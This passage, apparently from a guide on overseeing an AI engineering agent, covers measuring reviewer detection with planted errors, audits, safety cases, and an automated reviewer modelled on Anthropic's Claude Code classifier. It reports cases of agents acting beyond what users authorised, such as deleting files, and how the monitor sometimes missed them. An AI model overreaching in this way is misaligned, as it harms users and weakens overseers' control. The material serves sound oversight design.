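Being stricter can still be worthwhile. In the second quarter, the reviewers catch 0.6 more errors a week on average and reject 4.7 more correct results, or about eight unnecessary rejections for each extra error caught. That is clearly worthwhile for flap brackets but probably not for cover plates. To catch more errors without the extra rejections, the firm has to give its reviewers information that lets them tell wrong results from right ones, such as the original load table or a stress calculated by a second method.

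With only 40 planted errors, d′ is uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction, so even a rise to 2.49 could be luck. The assumption of two bell curves is also a simplification, because an engineer who opens the load table may be certain that the load is backwards, while one who doesn't may have no suspicion at all. The firm should always report both rates alongside d′.

Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a measure like d′ for threat image projection because they lacked the second rate. The airport's system recorded only how many bags screeners had stopped, and many of those were stopped correctly because they held too much liquid or broke some other rule.

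### Auditing the results that nobody reviewed

To estimate how many wrong results the triggers miss, the firm has to audit some of the 300 results it releases each week without review. Errors planted in the review queue can't be used to estimate this.

Two of those 300 are wrong. If an engineer audits 30 of them at random each week, she will find one error every five weeks on average. Over a 13-week quarter, she will audit 390 results and can expect to find two or three errors.

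If she finds three missed errors, the estimated rate is 3 / 390 × 300, or about 2.3 a week, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.5 to 6.7.

The firm also needs to know how many wrong results the triggers sent to review. It can't count them directly, because reviewers miss some, but it can estimate the number using the reviewers' detection rate on planted errors. If reviewers make 4.2 justified rejections a week on average and detect 70% of errors, about 4.2 / 0.7, or six, wrong results reach them each week. Coverage is then 6 / (6 + 2.3), or 72%. Given the interval for the errors the triggers missed, coverage could be between 47% and 93%, and uncertainty in the detection rate widens that range further.

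A quarter in which the audit finds no errors is limited evidence that the review works. By the formula for runs without a miss, 390 correct results in a row support an error rate below 0.77%, which still allows 2.3 wrong results a week. The invented firm releases two wrong results a week, and its audit would find none in about 6% of quarters.

These calculations assume that the auditor finds every error in the results she checks. If she finds only 70% of them, the firm will underestimate how many errors its triggers miss. An audit therefore has to be more thorough than a normal review. Ideally, the auditor does an independent calculation from the drawing and the load table. The firm should plant a few errors in the audits too.

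For each error that an audit finds, the firm also has to recall the result, stop work on the part and search for other results with the same cause. For example, if the agent misread one supplier's load table, it may have misread all of that supplier's tables.

### Second reviews and later defects

Planted errors are artificial, so the firm also needs some evidence of how reviewers handle real ones. It can get this by giving a result to a second engineer who doesn't know what the first decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this practice for firearms evidence. In a stress office, the second engineer should receive the original package without the first reviewer's notes, and ideally shouldn't know that it is a second review.

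Comparing two independent reviews can give an estimate of how many errors both engineers missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose two engineers each review the same 200 escalated results. The first finds eight errors, and the second finds nine, including six of the first engineer's eight. This suggests that the second engineer detects 75% of errors. If her nine are 75% of the total, there are 12 errors. Together the engineers found 11, so there is probably one that both missed.

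The estimate is too low if both engineers tend to miss the same things. For example, if neither received the letter with the 1.04 load factor, the errors it would have exposed are missing from both lists, and the calculation can't account for them. A third engineer also has to settle each disagreement, since the one who rejected the result may be wrong.

Defects found later are the other source of evidence. When a part fails a test, doesn't fit or cracks in service, somebody should trace the problem back to the analysis and check whether the agent's result was wrong. If it was, the firm needs to know whether the triggers missed the error or a reviewer approved it, and what the reviewer had on screen at the time. These cases are the best material for new planted errors.

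The absence of later defects is weak evidence that the review works. Suppose the agent underestimates a stress by 10% on a bracket with a reported margin of 0.5. The bracket will probably never fail, so nobody will trace the mistake, and the agent may repeat it on a part with no margin to spare. Fatigue cracks can also take years to appear, and by then the firm may have replaced the agent several times.

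### A quarterly measurement plan

The invented firm could combine these methods as follows. The amounts and thresholds are examples, and a real firm should set its own before it sees any results.

| Measure | Amount per quarter | What to expect if nothing changes | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 40, ten of each type | 28 found | 23 or fewer found, or four or fewer of any one type |
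| False rejections | All rejected results, about 1,200 correct results reviewed | 5% | Above 10% |
| Audits of unescalated results | 390 | Two or three errors | After every error; review all triggers if there are six or more |
| Blind second reviews | 104, or eight a week | One or two errors that the first reviewer approved | After any error that could injure someone |
| Later defects | All of them | No reliable figure | After any that began with a wrong AI output |

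The threshold of 23 planted errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. If the true detection rate is still 70%, the reviewers will find 23 or fewer about 6% of the time, and the firm will investigate unnecessarily. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the firm will detect the drop about 87% of the time. The threshold of six audit errors is much less sensitive. If the triggers start to miss four errors a week instead of two, the firm has only about a 40% chance of noticing within one quarter, so it should also check the total for the past year.

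Reviewers found only three of the ten missing load factors, so that error type has already crossed its threshold. The firm should first check whether the package contained the letter with the factor. If it did, the firm can require reviewers to list every document that modifies the loads. Meanwhile, a second engineer should check the load factors on severe parts. If detection falls for all error types at once, the cause is more likely to be workload or fatigue, and the firm should slow the agent down until detection recovers on the next set of planted errors.

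Someone outside the review has to run the measurement plan, because it also tests the chief engineer's performance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs and people who monitor aggregate data over days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. A quality manager could take the second role if they don't report to the chief engineer or to anyone responsible for meeting a delivery date.

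At 45 minutes each, the planted errors, audits and second reviews take about 400 hours a quarter, or 31 hours a week on top of the 75 that the firm already spends on review. Thorough audits would take longer. The current reviewers can't take this on without using up the spare time that keeps their queue short, so the firm needs at least one more engineer. Audits take up nearly three-quarters of the added time. A smaller firm could audit ten results a week, but would then expect to find an error only about once every 15 weeks.

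## How much safety the review adds, and what else is needed

Once the invented firm has measured its coverage (r) and detection rate (d), it can estimate how many wrong results still get out. The triggers escalate a share r of the wrong results, and the reviewers catch a share d of those. Together they stop r × d of the total, so

released errors = wrong outputs × (1 − r × d)

The agent produces 8 wrong results a week, and coverage is 75%. The reviewers found 70% of the planted errors but will probably find fewer real ones, so suppose that d is 0.5. The triggers escalate six of the eight wrong results, the reviewers catch three, and five get out. Like the rest of the firm's figures, those in this table are invented:

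| Arrangement | r | d | Released errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | none | 8 |
| Current review | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Much better reviews | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Perfect reviews | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Escalate everything to the same reviewers | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |

Managers are most likely to misjudge the last row. The firm's five reviewers have a combined 100 hours a week, so if the firm escalated all 400 results, each result would get 15 minutes of review instead of 45. If the shorter reviews cut the detection rate to 25%, the firm would release six errors, one more than before. Escalating everything reduces the number of released errors only if the detection rate stays above 37.5%.

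Because the formula multiplies r by d, the firm gains more by raising whichever is lower. Raising detection by ten percentage points would prevent another 0.6 errors a week, compared with 0.4 for the same increase in coverage.

Even good reviews reduce released errors only modestly by the standards of safety engineering. To cut them tenfold, the firm would need coverage and detection of about 95% each. Its reviewers would have to find 59 planted errors in a row to support that detection rate with 95% confidence.

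The formula also counts a wrong cover plate and a wrong flap bracket equally, so the firm should run it separately for parts whose failure would be severe. If the severity list works, coverage for those parts is close to 100%, and the result depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

### What a safety case can credit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three claims a safety case can include about an AI component. The first is that its failures would do no harm. The second is that other parts of the system, including people, will stop a failure from causing harm. The third is that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates, and that the remaining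 risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

An engineer's review supports the claim that something will stop an AI failure, but a written review procedure is poor evidence for that claim. Some wrong AI outputs look plausible, and Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns against assuming that an operator will intervene in such cases. Reviewers' statements about what they would do are also weak evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

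The credit given to the review should therefore be based on measured detection, with allowance for uncertainty. If the firm's best estimates of 72% coverage and 70% detection are right, the review stops about half of all wrong results. At the lower ends of their 95% intervals, 47% and 53%, it stops only about a quarter. Both rates are unlikely to be that low at once, but reviewers probably catch planted errors more often than real ones. A figure between a quarter and a half, such as the three in eight used above, is reasonable.

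The safety case should also state the conditions under which the firm measured that figure. For example, the measurement might cover only metal parts, reviews of about 45 minutes, packages that include every document modifying the loads, and one version of the agent. If the chief engineer starts doing 20-minute reviews, the firm can no longer claim credit for the review until it has measured again.

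Updates to the agent are harder to judge. According to Adelard, a change to a machine-learning model can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change, so test results apply only to the version tested. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which reports on trials with nuclear companies and is not a formal regulatory position, accepts that some changes don't require full revalidation. It suggests assessing the effect of each change first. A new template for the agent's reports probably needs little testing, while a new language model needs to be tested on a new set of planted errors.

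### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the firm adds an automatic check on all 400 results, and the check catches 60% of wrong results in tests. If it does equally well on the five wrong results that now get out, it will catch three and leave two.

But the new check may miss those five errors for the same reason that the triggers and the reviewers did. If all five involve a load factor in a letter that the check never receives, it will miss all five. A safety case that multiplied the two miss rates together, as if the five were a random sample of errors, would then greatly underestimate how many errors go undetected.

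The firm therefore needs to know how well the new check finds errors that the existing ones miss, which it can measure with its planted errors. Last quarter the reviewers missed 12 of 40, and seven of those 12 were missing load factors. Suppose the new check finds every planted error except the 10 missing load factors. It finds 30 of 40, or 75%, but only 5 of the 12 that the reviewers missed, or 42%. The 42% belongs in the safety case, and its 95% interval is wide, from 15% to 72%.

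Checks tend to fail together when they share a source, such as a load file or one engineer's instructions. Using two AI models doesn't necessarily help. Adelard notes that developers can make models differ slightly by training them on different subsets of the data, but the effect is unpredictable, and incomplete requirements or incorrect training data could still cause errors in both.

People can also fail at the same time. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

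### What other checks can add

The firm has several ways to catch errors that its reviewers miss or to prevent them. Each has its own blind spot:

| Addition | What it could do for the flap bracket | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified tool | Compare the direction of every load in the model with the load table | A mistake in the load table |
| Separate analysis by another method | Calculate 300 megapascals from the drawing and load table | An assumption that both analyses share |
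| Physical test | Measure the real stress under load | A test load copied from the agent's model |
| Formal proof | Prove that the program transferring the loads never reverses one | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Limits on the agent | Stop it from changing the loads | Mistakes in anything it can still change |
| Automated reviewer | Notice that the model contradicts the load table | A mistake that both AI models make |

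Verified tools are limited because, as Adelard explains, a conventional program usually can't work out the right answer to a task given to an AI system. If it could, the firm would use that program instead. Design work is often an exception, since checking a finished design can be much easier than finding it. An agent could propose a hundred lighter brackets, most of them bad, and a verified tool could reject the weak ones. According to Adelard, AI may be justifiable in this kind of work even if it often fails. The tool still needs the right loads, which must come from a source other than the agent.

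A separate analysis is the most direct check on a stress result, but it takes the most engineering time. At four hours each, repeating all 400 analyses by hand would take 1,600 hours a week, so the firm would have to reserve this check for parts whose failure would be severe.

A physical test doesn't rely on anyone's model, but its result can mislead. Engineers normally set the allowable stress low enough that nearly all samples of the material are stronger, so a typical flap bracket might survive the test even though its real peak stress of 300 megapascals is above the allowable 270. Strain gauges, which measure how far the metal stretches, would show that the stress was much higher than the agent's figure of 180. Testing also has to wait until the firm has made a part, and a short test shows little about fatigue.

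Formal proof suits requirements that an engineer can state precisely, such as that a valve controller never opens the valve while the pressure is above 10 bar. A proof covers every sequence of inputs that the requirement allows, including those nobody thought to test. A small program can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system wrote the proof. The engineer then has to judge whether the requirement is the right one. If the pressure sensor can stick at 9 bar, the valve may still open at 12 bar even though the proof is correct. It is harder to prove that a bracket is strong enough, because any proof would be about a model of the bracket and its loads.

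Limiting what the agent may change reduces how many wrong results it produces. The firm could have a verified tool copy the loads directly from the load table and give the agent no permission to edit them. This would make the reversed side load impossible, so nobody would have to detect it. If limits like this halved the wrong results to four a week, and r and d stayed the same, the firm would release 2.5 errors a week. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would have about the same effect but would probably be much harder.

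Tighter limits reduce what the agent can contribute. Adelard also points out that safe limits don't by themselves justify using AI, since a random number generator would be just as safe within them.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks the first one's actions. The reviewer in Claude Code, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 human testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how an early version worked.

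The check has two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. On its own, this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. When it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence before deciding, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

The second stage also let more bad actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do more than its user had authorised, such as deleting files that it wrongly judged to be in the way. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full check missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

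The check receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, mainly because an attacker could hide instructions there. When Anthropic tried including both, the check did worse on the test set of overreaching actions. A stress office could withhold the agent's report from its automated reviewer, but the reviewer would still need the tool log to check which loads the analysis software received.

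In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An automated reviewer in a stress office might make a similar mistake by applying a waiver for last year's bracket to this year's.

The 17% doesn't estimate how many stress errors such a reviewer would miss, because Anthropic's check judges whether an action is authorised. An agent can reverse a side load without doing anything unauthorised. The closest use in a stress office would be enforcing limits, such as blocking an agent that tries to edit a locked load file. To estimate how many wrong stresses the reviewer would miss, the firm would have to test it on errors the firm had planted.

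Anthropic cautions that its automated check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully. The firm should therefore keep its engineers' reviews of severe parts and add an automated reviewer. It could also copy Anthropic's rule of stopping the agent and calling a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

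### The dispute over human approval

Financial regulators voiced some of the clearest doubts about human approval in 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. A month earlier, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

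Companies have made similar arguments. Several participants at the Bank of England's (2026) roundtables with banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around whole AI systems. These firms have a commercial interest in fewer approvals, but they could still be right.

In finance, a trading agent may have to act within seconds, whereas in structural engineering a bracket can usually wait a few days for approval. Breeden was also talking about approval of every action, while selective escalation requires approval of only some. In nuclear work, Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for AI, though it may not suit rapid or high-volume decisions.

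The argument for relying less on approval holds regardless of speed, because reviewers miss many errors and their presence can persuade everyone else that the work is safe. Stein gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when operators of the American Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 because the system had wrongly classified them as threats, killing three people. The operators were well trained, but their training hadn't emphasised independent checking enough, and the circumstances made it difficult. An engineer has far more time than a missile crew, but if checking is difficult and the system is usually right, the engineer has a similar reason to accept its answer.

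Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations. If a manager doubles the agent's output without adding reviewers and a bracket later breaks, the chief engineer will still be the person who approved it.

The best reason to keep a human approver is that people can notice things nobody planned for. Every automated check looks for problems that someone anticipated. An engineer who has visited the hangar may know that mechanics hang a tool hoist from the flap bracket during maintenance. The hoist isn't in any load table, so a comparison with the load table won't find it. Planted errors won't measure this ability well, because the firm can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

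Accountability can improve the review itself, as well as settle who is legally liable. According to Stein, experiments found that people who felt personally accountable missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Merely complying with a procedure didn't give the same protection. The firm must also stay accountable. ONR says that a nuclear operator may pass some governance work to its suppliers but remains legally accountable.

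For any part whose failure would be severe, the firm needs a named approver who decides whether the part is acceptable, can refuse it, and answers for the decision. The firm should rely on the approver to catch errors only at the rate it has measured, and get most of its protection from limits and independent checks. To avoid blaming the chief engineer for conditions they don't control, the manager who sets the agent's output and the number of reviewers should sign for those conditions, and the chief engineer should have the power to slow the agent down.

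### Work the chief engineer cannot check

A chief engineer who lacks the right expertise can usually find a specialist who has it, but not if the AI system has used a method that no available expert understands. Such cases are likely to become more common as AI systems improve. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) reports that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024.

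If the chief engineer can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, the review will catch almost no errors, and escalation will only add delay. But the chief may be able to check an answer without understanding how the agent found it.

Suppose an agent claims that a steel frame can carry 20% more load than the firm's usual method allows. By a theorem from plasticity theory, the frame won't collapse under those loads if there is a set of internal stresses that balances them everywhere and never exceeds the steel's yield strength. The agent can find those stresses by any method, and a verified tool can then check the balance and the strength at every point. The theorem assumes a ductile material and doesn't cover buckling or fatigue, so an engineer has to check those separately.

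The chief should ask for this kind of evidence whenever possible. As with a computer-checked proof, the chief signs for the check and its assumptions, which people can understand, and doesn't have to vouch for the agent's method.

Other claims can't be checked so quickly. An agent might predict that a new composite will keep its strength for 30 years in seawater. The firm could test whether the agent's method correctly predicts how older materials aged, and 29 correct predictions in a row would support a success rate of 90%. But that rate applies to materials like those in the test, and the new composite may differ from them in a way that affects how it ages.

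An explanation from the agent is a poor substitute for checking its output. Adelard thinks AI models probably can't meaningfully explain their own behaviour, because that behaviour comes from data and not from a model of the system they are describing. Adelard also questions whether a model's written reasoning shows why it reached an answer or only leaves a record that people can trace. A chief engineer who can't follow the method is especially likely to find a fluent explanation convincing, because they can't spot any flaws in it.

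### When not to use the output

In some safety-critical applications, Adelard says, the risks may make it infeasible to use AI at all. For a part whose failure could injure someone, the chief engineer should refuse an AI output if:

- the only evidence for it is the agent's own report, or the agreement of another model that read the same inputs;
- nobody can say what observation or calculation would show that it was wrong;
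- the work falls outside the conditions in which the firm measured its review, and no independent check or test can make up for that;
- an established method would do the job about as well without the new ways of failing.

Adelard argues that an AI system offering only a marginal benefit on some inputs is unlikely to meet the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, particularly if it introduces significant new hazards.

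When the chief engineer refuses an output, the firm can sometimes change the design so that the disputed answer no longer matters, instead of repeating the analysis. If the flap bracket's stress is inversely proportional to its thickness, a bracket 1.5 times as thick would have a real peak stress of 200 megapascals and would pass with the side load in either direction. The aircraft would be slightly heavier, which may be acceptable if nobody can settle the load in time.

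Refusing to use the agent may not be safer, though, because engineers also make mistakes without AI. ONR expects risk assessments to compare an AI system with the alternatives over the system's whole life. Suppose the firm's engineers would make 12 errors in the 400 analyses, compared with the agent's eight. If review missed the same share, 7.5 errors would get through each week instead of five. The firm can't know which option is safer until it audits its engineers' unaided work as thoroughly as it audits the agent's.
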